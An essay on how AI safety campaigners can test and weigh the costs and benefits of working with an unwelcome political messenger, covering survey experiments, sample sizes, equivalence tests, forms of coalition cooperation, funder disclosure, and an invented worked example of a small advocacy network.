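The versions of the message differ only in the name attached. The control group shows whether the message does better than no message, and the unnamed version shows what the unwelcome name adds or takes away. The accepted messenger's version shows what the coalition would give up by using the unwelcome messenger instead.

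Existing tests of AI messages often leave out the messenger. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* used quotations from prominent people with strong views on AI, but removed the names so that reactions would be unbiased. This is a sensible way to compare arguments, but it can't show how the speaker's name affects reactions.

The text should be something the messenger has said or agreed to say, since a false attribution could become a news story. The test also reveals the plan to every supporter who takes part. A coalition can keep the plan quieter by recruiting sympathisers from a commercial survey panel, but most of them will never have given the campaign time or money, so they are poor stand-ins for volunteers.

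The survey should ask some questions before respondents read the text. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides wording that separates belief in a risk from support for a remedy. It asks whether AI "presents an opportunity or a risk to human society" and how far people agree that AI requires regulation, both on seven-point scales. Someone who worries only about jobs could give the highest risk rating on the first question, so a campaign about severe risk also needs a question about catastrophe. At this stage, the survey should also ask about party and about feelings towards several public figures, including the proposed messenger.

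After participants read the text, the survey measures belief, policy support and willingness to act with separate questions. Policy questions work better when they name a specific policy. In dial tests, Engagious found conservatives more receptive to specific interventions than to "more regulation" as a concept.

The three measures can move in different directions. Boiled Frogs' *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a British randomised trial in which reading an article raised support for environmental policies, lowered the share of people who saw themselves as environmentalists, and had no measurable effect on concern about climate change. A campaign that asked only about policy would have counted the article as a success and missed a sign that people were distancing themselves from the movement.

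*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence for measuring action separately from attitudes. British adults talked to an AI model that tried to persuade them to sign a real petition, while a control group discussed a neutral topic with one. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the next. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, supplying facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures.

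Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two effects, but with only 15 versions in one study and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. They found that attitudes shifted mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who did. This analysis was exploratory, but it matters for a coalition because it suggests a message can change what supporters do without changing their opinions.

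Their method of measuring action is worth copying. People who said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates. Only those who finished counted as having signed. A coalition could measure action the same way by offering its supporters a real volunteer shift or a letter to send to a legislator.

### How many people to ask

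The number of people needed depends mostly on the size of the loss the coalition wants to detect. Select Statistics, a consultancy, gives a standard formula for comparing two percentages:

people per version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares expected to say yes under each version. The 1.96 sets significance at 5 per cent, so the test would show a difference only one time in twenty if none existed. The 0.84 sets power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. For a fall from 80 to 75 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090.

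| Fall to be detected | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% to 70% | about 290 |
| 80% to 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | about 6,500 |
| 3% to 2% | about 3,800 |

The last row is there because few people take real action. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, about 3 per cent of people signed a petition on Change.org, so a test that counts signatures needs thousands of people to detect a one-third drop in signatures.

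A loss like those in the vaccine experiments is much easier to detect, but only if the coalition looks specifically at supporters who dislike the messenger. Suppose 40 per cent of supporters dislike the messenger and their support falls from 80 to 70 per cent, while everyone else's stays the same. Average support falls by only 4 points, and detecting that takes about 1,700 supporters per version. If the survey has already asked who dislikes the messenger, it needs only 290 of those people per version, which means surveying about 725 supporters per version.

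Many AI message tests are too small for this. On the funding site Manifund, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, proposed a test with about 1,600 participants and eight versions, so at most about 200 people would have seen each version. The proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, budgeted $13,175 for recruitment, or $4 to $8 a person depending on whether the 1,600 covered one country or two. At that price, testing four versions on one group would cost $18,000 to $36,000 with 1,090 people per version, and more than $100,000 with 6,500 per version.

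The group's later, larger trial measured willingness to act on different AI harms among 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on AI safety messaging. A coalition that can reach only 2,000 supporters would do better to test just two of the four versions, the one with the unwelcome name and the one with no name, on a thousand people each.

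### When a test finds no loss

Suppose a coalition shows its text to 200 supporters with the unwelcome name and 200 without it, and 80 per cent of each group back the policy. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way. A test of this size would miss a true loss of 5 points nearly four times in five.

Rainey (2014), in *Arguing for a Negligible Effect*, writes that political scientists often support a claim of "no effect" by showing that an estimate isn't statistically significant, an argument he calls quite weak. Favero et al. (2025) similarly note that researchers can learn little about an effect from a null result with a very large standard error. The coalition in this example has learned that it probably won't lose a tenth of its supporters, but it may still lose some.

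An equivalence test is more useful. The researcher decides in advance which differences are too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything bigger. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a chapter of a statistics textbook, gives the example of an experiment in which researchers tire people by having them carry heavy boxes and want to show that this doesn't affect their mood. They regard any difference under half a point as trivial, and average mood differs by 0.32 points between the groups. With 15 people in each group, the true difference could be almost a full point, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 in each group and the same averages, the data show that carrying the boxes lowered mood, but by less than half a point.

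A campaign needs to rule out losses but not gains, so it can use a one-sided version, which the chapter calls a test for non-inferiority. Suppose it could accept a loss of up to 3 points. It calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the change, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. If the whole range lies above −3, the campaign can treat the messenger as safe by its own standard. If the range extends to −3 or below, it can't, even if the estimate is zero.

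This takes more people than most campaigns expect. With 80 per cent support and a 3-point limit, about 2,200 people per version give an 80 per cent chance of passing if the name doesn't reduce support. If it reduces support by 1 point, the test needs about 5,000 per version. Calculators such as Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Compare 2 Proportions* do the arithmetic once the user has chosen the limit. The coalition should set the limit before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick one that its messenger passes.

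### From the survey to the news

In a survey, everyone reads the messenger's name and answers a question about the policy minutes later. In ordinary life, the name might appear deep in an article that many people never open. Skytte designed an experiment to address this difference. He sampled 70 articles about political proposals from a large pool of real news and prepared two versions of each, one with the parties' positions and one without. He showed them to representative samples of Americans, 12,177 people in all. The party cues had mostly modest effects on opinion.

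Earlier experiments with simplified, artificial cues found larger effects. PoliSciData's *Real News, Weak Party Cues*, a summary of the study, suggests that real coverage weakens cues because it is subtler, more ambiguous and fuller of policy detail. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* supports the point about detail. In its two large experiments, policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but getting people to think harder did not. A coalition that wants to limit the damage from an unwelcome messenger can therefore include more policy detail in its announcement, but asking supporters to think harder probably won't help.

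Skytte's result is encouraging for a coalition, but he averaged over many proposals and tested ordinary party cues, so a politician supporters detest could still do much more harm. A coalition can test the same endorsement as a bare headline and as a full news article. The headline shows something close to the worst case, while the article better reflects what most readers would experience.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging* (2023) helps predict how people respond to an argument that their party's leader opposes. The study surveyed more than 5,000 Trump and Biden voters in September 2021, covering 24 policy issues with 48 persuasive messages. Before giving an opinion on an issue, people saw their own leader's position, an argument against that position, both, or neither. For instance, some Trump voters read that a Senate report had cited the CIA's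 own conclusion that waterboarding rarely produced reliable intelligence, while others also learned that Trump supported waterboarding. The arguments changed people's opinions by a similar amount whether or not they also saw their leader's position.

The leaders' positions still mattered, and often moved people more than the arguments did. If naming a disliked messenger has a similar effect, it may reduce support more than a good argument increases it. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) adds that the survey presented the leaders' positions without the justifications that partisan media normally supply. Outside a survey, commentators would give supporters reasons to distrust the messenger.

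The effect can also shrink over time. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told people where Trump and Obama stood on five issues and surveyed them again three days later. About half of the original effect remained, even among people who had not given an opinion in the first survey. A coalition can also survey its respondents twice, but it will need many more of them to detect a smaller effect. If a 5-point loss shrinks to 2.5 points, detecting it takes about 4,200 people per version. Some respondents may also drop out between surveys, as about 9 per cent of Tappin and Hewitt's did.

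A survey taken now may miss the effect of a messenger who is already famous for the warning. The test would show almost no effect on someone who has heard Sanders attack AI companies all year, even if his earlier speeches had put that person off.

### Adding the gains and losses

Once a coalition has estimates for both groups, it can combine them. For each group it multiplies four numbers and then adds the results:

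net change = sum over groups of (size × share reached × change in support × political weight)

Suppose that of every 1,000 adults, 400 already support the campaign, 300 belong to the constituency it hopes to win, and the other 300 don't respond to the messenger. In the test, support falls by 3 points among existing supporters and rises by 5 points in the target constituency. If everyone hears the message and counts equally, the campaign loses 12 people and gains 15, a net gain of 3.

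The 3-point fall is an average, so it could mean that 100 of the 400 supporters detest the messenger and 12 of them leave, a rate close to those in the vaccine experiments, while the other 300 don't react.

Political weight is how much one person's support is worth to the campaign compared with another's. If one supporter in twenty writes to a legislator when asked and one newcomer in a hundred does, a supporter is worth five newcomers for that purpose. The campaign's small lead would disappear at a much lower ratio, once a supporter is worth more than 1.25 newcomers (15 divided by 12).

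Reach can change the answer just as much. A messenger who speaks mainly on outlets that supporters never watch might reach 20 per cent of them and 60 per cent of the newcomers. The campaign would then lose 2.4 people and gain 9. But supporters follow the campaign's news more closely than anyone else, so a messenger who appears on the campaign's own platform is at least as likely to reach a larger share of supporters than of newcomers.

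| Share who hear the messenger | Supporters | Newcomers | Net | Gain vanishes when a supporter counts for more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −12 | +15 | +3 | 1.25 newcomers |
| 20% of supporters, 60% of newcomers | −2.4 | +9 | +6.6 | 3.75 newcomers |
| 80% of supporters, 30% of newcomers | −9.6 | +4.5 | −5.1 | 0.47 newcomers |

In the third case the campaign loses even if supporters and newcomers count equally. Choosing an outlet that only the new constituency follows may therefore matter as much as choosing the messenger, provided supporters don't hear about the appearance later from the campaign's critics.

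The net gain also has a wide margin of error. Suppose the 3-point loss and the 5-point gain both come from tests with 1,090 people per version, and about 40 per cent of the newcomers initially backed the policy. The net gain of 3 people per 1,000 could then be anything from a loss of about 15 to a gain of about 21. A test that can reliably detect a five-point fall is far too small to show whether a net change this close to zero is a gain or a loss, so the result is best read as a tie.

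The calculation is more useful for setting the limit in an equivalence test. With a gain of 15 points, the campaign breaks even if support among its 400 supporters falls by 3.75 points. If a test, which would need about 1,400 people per version, rules out a loss that large, the messenger is worth using on these figures. If the campaign gives supporters double weight, the limit drops to just under 1.9 points and the test needs about four times as many people.

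It also helps to total the gains and losses separately for belief, policy support and action. If newcomers mainly change their opinions while supporters mainly change what they do, as the petition experiments suggest, some totals may be positive and others negative. Suppose that willingness to volunteer falls by 3 points among supporters and rises by 1 point among newcomers. The campaign then loses 12 volunteers and gains 3, although its total for policy support is still positive.

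### What the sum leaves out

Votes in a legislature often aren't interchangeable, so a campaign's net gain in supporters can be misleading. Most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, which usually means support from both parties. A campaign that gains 15 people who vote Democratic and loses 12 who vote Republican has a net gain of 3, but it may have lost the senators it needed. A campaign that needs both parties should count gains and losses separately for each and reject a messenger who causes a serious loss in either.

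AI campaigners have bipartisan support to lose. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and that 86 per cent of respondents wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

A second omission is slow change, such as the growth in Republican climate scepticism that Merkley and Stecula link to Democratic leaders' advocacy. Suppose 350 of the 1,000 adults belong to the party opposed to the messenger, and their support drops by one percentage point a year because they come to see the issue as the other side's. The campaign loses 3.5 supporters in the first year, which is easy to overlook beside a gain of 15, but the loss reaches 17.5 after five years.

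Weighing gains against losses also assumes that the campaign will keep asking for the same thing. New members bring their own priorities, so a larger campaign may demand something different from what its founders wanted. This possibility is the main objection to broad coalitions on AI, and no survey of supporters can measure it before the alliance begins.

### The case for a broad AI coalition

AI safety advocates are few, and Understanding AI concludes that they need allies to build a mass movement. Some possible allies, such as local opponents of data centres, have real power. About 40 per cent of the proposed data centres that met local opposition in 2025 were cancelled, and the cancelled projects represented more than $50 billion in spending. No safety group has stopped anything on that scale through public pressure.

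The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration offers one way to bring such groups together, by asking them to agree on principles while keeping their separate reasons. The polling suggests that such agreement is possible. Battiston and colleagues also found that the most people followed through on a moderate request. Of those who actually signed a petition on Change.org, 52 per cent chose the balanced one, 36 per cent the pessimistic one and 12 per cent the optimistic one. The petitions concerned jobs and automation, so these results are only a rough guide to advocacy about severe risk.

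Agreement on principles is weaker evidence of agreement on a law. Bannon and Sanders shared a platform but disagreed about China, a central question for anyone who wants a worldwide pause. The gap may be narrower among voters. In the Engagious focus groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Only a handful of people were involved, but this suggests that a coalition should ask Republicans about a treaty before assuming they will reject it.

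Left populists make a different argument, based on trust. The data-centre writer who commented on Transformer's article argues that most people in the movement want cheap energy and secure jobs, and that neither demand conflicts with preventing catastrophe. On this view, Sanders can deliver the warning to them because nobody suspects him of advertising for technology companies and he takes their environmental concerns seriously. The commenter wants safety advocates to make deals with the populist left to gain a mass political base.

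This account fits the Bayesian explanation of endorsements, in which a warning counts for more when the speaker gains nothing from a false alarm, but the evidence is mixed. Sanders's remarks on existential risk alienated some of the labour left, according to the writer Brian Merchant, even though that audience trusts Sanders about as much as it trusts any messenger. Giving union members the same warning with and without his name, as in the experiment described above, would easily settle the disagreement.

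British campaigners have tried such an alliance on a small scale. *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own account, calls its February 2026 march with Pull the Plug "a great success of coalition building". Around 300 people took part, half from each group, and several major newspapers covered it. The programmer Phil Hazelden, a PauseAI sympathiser, left the march unwilling to support what he had heard. His reaction doesn't outweigh the turnout, but the march may only have brought together people who already followed one group or the other. To tell whether it gained supporters from the alliance, PauseAI would need to know how many of Pull the Plug's people came to its next event.

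Supporters of a broad coalition also point to the climate movement. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab calls "strategic and tactical diversity" a key lesson of that movement, with some groups trying to change public thinking and others pressing for specific measures. Linking immediate harms such as traffic pollution to long-term risk helped make the problem tangible. But the movement also became closely tied to Democrats, and a coalition should avoid doing the same.

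### The doubts about a junior partner

Anton Leicht objects that the larger environmental and labour groups will prevail whenever their aims conflict with those of safety advocates. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, agrees that safety is a "very junior partner" and cites the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez data-centre bill as evidence. The bill called for AI to be "safe and effective" but defined neither word. It proposed export restrictions to stop companies from moving abroad, which Hashim calls a stopgap at best, and did not discuss how to reach an international treaty.

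The bill is reasonable evidence that safety concerns can end up as a label on someone else's policy. People whom a coalition counts as partners on AI may also compete for the same seat. In California, Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed the safety bill SB 1047, ran for Congress against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

Yet Sanders, the most prominent of the larger partners, has since moved towards the safety movement, and by September 2026 he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence itself. Leicht's prediction also applies only where aims conflict, and populists of both parties and safety advocates all opposed the 2025 ban on state AI laws. The carbon tax in Washington State is a better example of what Leicht fears, since its backers and their natural allies wanted to spend the same revenue on different things.

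Hashim does not reject the alliance. He thinks that technocratic solutions with real force are unlikely in the current political climate, and that populism may be the only way for existential risk to get a hearing. But he questions whether anyone can build a lasting coalition that cares about both present and catastrophic harms, and he found the basis for one weak.

Being a junior partner can still be the better choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a broad coalition has a 20 per cent chance of passing a law that contains a third of what safety advocates want, and that advocates working alone have a 3 per cent chance of getting everything. On average, the coalition would achieve about 7 per cent of their aims, compared with 3 per cent for working alone. The coalition would be the worse choice if its law contained less than 15 per cent of what they want.

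The comparison also assumes that a weak law does no harm. A moratorium that pushed AI development into countries with fewer safeguards could leave safety advocates worse off than no law, and after passing a weak law Congress might consider the subject closed for years. Before joining a coalition, a safety group therefore needs to decide which provisions are essential and find out whether its larger partners would give them up in negotiations.

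## Choosing how to work with an unwelcome ally

A coalition that has weighed its likely gains and losses still has to decide how closely to work with the messenger, from running an organisation together to having no contact.

### Five forms of cooperation

The table runs from the closest form to the loosest.

| Form | What supporters see | What the new constituency sees | What tends to go wrong |
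|---|---|---|---|
| Shared organisation | The messenger's name on the letterhead, with a say over policy and money | A cause that its own leader helps to run | Policy disputes turn into fights over control, and leaving means resigning |
| Joint stage | Their leaders photographed beside someone they dislike | Its own leader, among speakers it may dislike | Speakers stray from the agreed subject, and the picture travels without the argument |
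| Common statement | A disliked name in a list of others | A familiar name under a short text | The wording becomes vague, and signers later disagree about what it meant |
| Parallel campaigns for the same law | Their own group's usual campaign | Its own leader's campaign | The campaigns back different versions of the bill, or critics reveal contacts that neither had mentioned |
| No contact | No link, unless the messenger praises the group anyway | Whatever the messenger tells it | The two campaigns undercut each other by accident |

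The Pro-Human AI Coalition is a shared body of more than 50 organisations, with its own chief executive and programmes on policy and campaign messages. Anyone who joins such a body has to answer for whatever its staff publish next, rather than for the one text they would answer for by signing a statement. Shared membership is also hard to undo, as SANE found when it closed its New York groups in 1960.

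Organisers of a joint event can agree on the subject but can't control what speakers say, as when Sanders criticised Trump at the September 2026 assembly. Refusing all contact with an unwelcome ally doesn't guarantee that it will stay away. The Soviet Union encouraged Western peace protests even while European Nuclear Disarmament kept its distance from both blocs.

### Endorsement by one side, both sides or experts

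The form of cooperation determines whose names appear next to the messenger's, which can matter a good deal. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each person read a pandemic management plan randomly attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts, then rated it from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support). The table shows the average ratings for everyone who leaned towards one side or the other.

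| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| The other side's politicians | 0.66 |
| Politicians from both sides | 0.93 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| Their own side's politicians | 1.00 |

Adding the other side's politicians to those from people's own side lowered support by 0.07 points, which could be chance. Leaving out the politicians from their own side lowered it by 0.34 points. If these results carry over, a coalition that must work with an unwelcome politician should also get someone its supporters like to sign the same text.

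The differences were small on a seven-point scale and varied by country. Proposers' politics divided people most in Sweden and Italy and hardly at all in the United Kingdom. They mattered much more in a follow-up about plans for sharing vaccines with other countries, which Flores and colleagues ran in the United States around the 2020 presidential election. Democrats rated a plan 1.13 when it came from Biden and his party and −0.15 when it came from Trump and his. Republicans rated a plan 1.36 when it came from their own side and −0.05 when it came from the other.

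Every version named a proposer, so the experiments can't show whether the other side's name lowered support or a name from the supporters' own side raised it. No version paired an expert with a disliked politician, either. When Baxter-King and colleagues tested that pairing, Fauci's name only partly offset the effect of Trump's among Democrats. An expert's signature may therefore protect a coalition less than a signature from the supporters' own side.

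In *When it comes to managing COVID, people place party over policy*, published by the lead researchers' university, CU Boulder, Flores recommends that nonpartisan experts speak before politicians do. This is sensible advice for a new issue, but the experiments did not vary who spoke first.

### How lawmakers respond to mixed coalitions

A coalition may accept losing some supporters if lawmakers give more weight to a group of unlike partners. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studied organisations that lobbied for poor Americans before the federal welfare reform of 1996. Phinney argues that they made up for having little money by lobbying with very different partners, who brought other resources and information.

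Diverse coalitions don't always do better. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diversity here meant different kinds of interest, such as businesses and campaigning organisations, working together. The more diverse coalitions succeeded more often on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less often on issues that attracted few.

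Junk expected this pattern because, when many groups are fighting over a decision, policymakers worry more about choosing something that lacks broad support, and coalition partners have a stronger incentive to settle their differences. On a quiet issue, the partners still face the difficulties of working together, including the risk to their reputations, but gain less from showing broad support. Junk's evidence is a correlation, so some of these coalitions may have succeeded for other reasons. An unlikely ally seems more useful in a public fight over a ban on superintelligence than on a technical rule about how companies report accidents.

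A politician from the other party may add little to a group's influence with regulators. Dwidar's *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2021) examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions. A union, a church and a scientific society might therefore help an AI safety group more with a regulator than two politicians from opposing parties would.

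Congress is different, because most Senate bills need votes from both parties. Podcast host Matt Grossmann says in the Niskanen Center's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* that American interest groups increasingly build coalitions within one party, although historically this hasn't been the most effective way to change policy. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that a mix of parties can also lead member groups to contribute more, if they see it as a sign that the coalition will win.

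### Who should do the recruiting

A coalition that wants to reach a new constituency might ask its current members to recruit there. Page and Ruebeck (2025), in *Reaching Across the Aisle*, tested this in the American climate movement. They gave 8,937 Democrats who believed in human-caused climate change a chance to email Congress about it. Some learned that if they sent an email, later participants would receive an invitation from them to do the same. Others learned that later participants would hear about their email only after those participants had decided whether to send their own. A control group heard nothing about later participants.

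In these groups, 47, 44 and 31 per cent respectively sent an email. The 3-point difference between the first two is the effect of being able to influence someone, and it was only just statistically significant. The larger gap between the third group and the other two suggests that people act more readily when others will know about it.

For each of 20 strangers, 1,023 of the Democrats who had sent an email then chose between telling the stranger about it and having the researchers donate to a carbon-offset scheme. The Democrats knew that every stranger believed people were causing climate change. The chance to influence a stranger's decision raised the share who chose to tell by 54 percentage points if the stranger was a Democrat and by 42 if the stranger was a Republican, according to *Climate Action Outreach by Democrats in an Online Network in the USA*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network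 that helped fund the work.

They were right to expect less from Republicans. When the researchers relayed real invitations, emailing rose by 5.8 percentage points among Democrats and 2.1 among Republicans. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Reaching across the aisle*, Page and Ruebeck (2023) give these as relative increases of 23 and 25 per cent. The relative increases were similar because far fewer Republicans were emailing to begin with. On average, the invitations did not make Republicans less likely to email.

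The Democrats also expected Republicans to dislike them. When they could hide their party, they showed it to 91 per cent of Democratic strangers but only 34 per cent of the Republicans they could still influence. They guessed that hiding it would make an invitation to a Republican more than three times as effective, though this effect was not measured. Even with their party hidden, they preferred to invite Democrats. Page and Ruebeck attribute this preference to the Democrats' own dislike of Republicans. That explanation is less certain than the preference itself, because in 2023 they had concluded that dislike played no part.

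Volunteers from one party were thus less willing to recruit across party lines and about a third as effective when they did. A coalition should have people who already belong to the new constituency do this recruiting, even if it has only a few. The trial had no Republican senders, so it didn't measure how much better they would do. Page and Ruebeck suggest building parallel movements or trying to reduce the dislike, for example through conversations between the parties' members.

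Cross-party invitations could still be worthwhile where votes are scarce. At these rates, a Democrat would have to invite 2.8 times as many Republicans as Democrats to produce the same number of emails. The extra invitations would be worth sending if a Republican senator gives one Republican's email as much weight as three from Democrats.

### A different messenger for each audience

Parallel campaigns let each audience hear from someone it trusts instead of a politician it dislikes. That person also knows which reasons matter to the audience. A pastor can talk about human dignity and a union organiser about surveillance at work, while both ask for the same safety tests.

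The coalition should assume that each audience will eventually see what the other was told. Journalists attend meetings, members forward emails, and opponents benefit from putting the two messages side by side. The coalition can still give each audience different reasons to support the same law, as long as the reasons don't conflict. A group that tells progressives its bill would pause AI development and tells conservatives the bill would help America stay ahead of China will look dishonest to both.

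Promising incompatible things would also be dishonest, because people give their names, money and time based on what a campaign tells them it will do. A simple check is to write one description of the bill, including its costs, and require every messenger to use it, while letting them choose their own reasons and examples.

An organisation's spending can also contradict its speakers, as Rozen reported in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (2026). A coalition considering a company as its messenger should therefore check what the company and its leaders fund.

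### Telling partners who pays

Some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI was funding it. The coalition had disclosed the connection in OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign filing signed on 8 January, where the committee's name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". But neither its website nor its messages to the groups it approached mentioned the company, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which cites the San Francisco Standard. One nonprofit leader described "a very grimy feeling". Futurism's *Open Secrets* reports that at least two organisations withdrew.

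Disclosure would not have satisfied everyone. The coalition was promoting a measure that Common Sense Media (2026) and OpenAI had openly announced on 9 January, after merging their rival ballot initiatives. The partnership was unexpected because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill backed by Common Sense Media the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. In March the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, joined child-safety advocates in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. These critics knew who was behind the measure and opposed what it would do. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2026) objected that its protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue.

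A campaign should therefore name its main funders in its first message to any potential partner, before asking for a signature. It should also explain whether a funder can change the campaign's policy, since a partner may accept money from a company but refuse to let it write the law.

### What to watch after the announcement

Before the announcement, the coalition should record how many people normally leave, donate and volunteer each month, and survey a sample of supporters it can survey again later. It should separate the results for supporters who dislike the messenger from those for everyone else. If both groups leave at the same rate, the cause is probably something else, such as bad news about the campaign or the end of the summer holidays. If only supporters who dislike the messenger leave, the messenger is the most likely cause.

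Small numbers vary a lot by chance. When people leave independently of each other, the number leaving each month typically varies by about the square root of the average. For a group that usually loses 25 donors a month, that is 5, so anything from 15 to 35 departures is unremarkable, but 50 would be a real loss. Departures often come in clusters because friends leave together, so if the group has records from earlier years, they are a better guide than the formula.

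Such a calculation doesn't work for a handful of allied organisations. If one of six partners refuses to sign a letter, someone should phone and ask why. The partner may dislike the messenger, object to the text or have missed the deadline. Volunteers seldom announce that they have lost interest, so it is worth tracking both resignations and the share who answer a call for help.

Donors can change their minds long after the first news reports. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife promised $50 million to Leading the Future, one of the AI industry's super PACs. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he was withdrawing his support about a year later, after intense criticism. His case differs from that of an ordinary donor who dislikes a new messenger, because he was a target of the criticism. Still, a coalition should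 keep checking donations for at least a year and not spend pledges before the money arrives.

Before working with the messenger, the coalition should decide what would make it stop, since nobody yet has a reputation tied to the arrangement. It might stop if it loses more than a set number of supporters, if an ally it can't replace leaves, or if the messenger drops an essential demand. Stopping can also alienate people who welcomed the messenger. Limiting the agreement to one event or one bill reduces this problem, because the arrangement then ends without the coalition having to expel the messenger.

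### A worked example

The Ashdown Network, an invented group, campaigns for a bill that would require independent safety tests before companies release their most powerful AI models. It has 2,000 members and six partner organisations. Senator Hale, also invented, offers to hold a joint rally with the network. She supports the bill and her party's voters trust her, but 800 of the network's members strongly dislike her, mostly because of her record on immigration.

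The network starts by asking some of those members what worries them. Hardly any think Hale would gain from a false alarm about AI, so her support probably won't weaken their belief in the danger. But several say they would stop volunteering. The network then decides not to trade away independent testing or the penalty for skipping it. Hale's office confirms in writing that she supports both.

Hale will promote the bill whatever the network does, so an announcement that left her out would describe a choice the network doesn't have. The network instead tests three announcements that describe its available options. It randomly assigns each of the 1,500 members who answer its survey to one announcement. Each group has 500 members, including 200 who dislike Hale. The network then asks them whether they would volunteer in the next three months.

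| Announcement | Members who dislike Hale and would volunteer |
|---|---|
| Separate campaigns for the same bill | 60% |
| Common statement, also signed by a senator the members like | 57% |
| Joint rally with Hale | 46% |

Among the 800 members who dislike Hale, the rally lowers volunteering by 14 points compared with separate campaigns, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. That is about 112 fewer volunteers, though the loss could be as small as 35 or as large as 190. The 3-point difference for the statement could be chance, but the data also fit a loss of up to 13 points. Other members react much the same to all three announcements, and about 90 per cent of members believe in the danger whichever one they read.

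The network then surveys 3,000 of Hale's voters to estimate what the rally would gain. It finds that 44 per cent support the bill when she promotes it alone and 45 per cent when she does so at a rally with the network. The difference is within the margin of error of nearly 4 points, so the rally might add a few supporters, but Hale seems able to win most supporters by herself. The balance is therefore against the rally.

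Senators are a separate audience. AI companies and unions are both lobbying hard on the bill, and Junk found that diverse coalitions did better in those conditions. The network declines the rally and offers Hale a one-page statement about the bill. She signs it along with the senator members like, two computer scientists and four of the six partners. Of the remaining two partners, one has no time to consult its board, and the other, a refugee charity, refuses because of Hale but agrees to keep lobbying for the bill under its own name.

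On the evening before publication, the network's director emails every member. The director lists the signers, gives the reasons for working with Hale, and explains that Hale has given no money and has no say over the network's policy. The director also tells members that the network will withdraw if more than 40 extra people leave in three months, or if Hale abandons either essential provision.

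In a normal month, 10 of the members who dislike Hale leave, along with 15 others. In the first month after the announcement, 24 of the members who dislike Hale leave, along with 14 others. Chance would usually produce between 4 and 16 departures among those who dislike Hale, so the loss is real. Another 15 of them leave in the second month and 9 in the third. That makes 48 over three months, when the network would have expected 30, so the statement has probably cost it about 18 members. The network stays with the statement because this is fewer than half the number it had set as its limit.

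In the fourth month Hale proposes an amendment that would let companies test their own models. Departures have returned to normal, but the network had called independent testing one of two essential provisions, so it asks her to withdraw the amendment within a week. When she refuses, it takes its name off the statement, tells its members and partners why, and goes on campaigning for the original bill.
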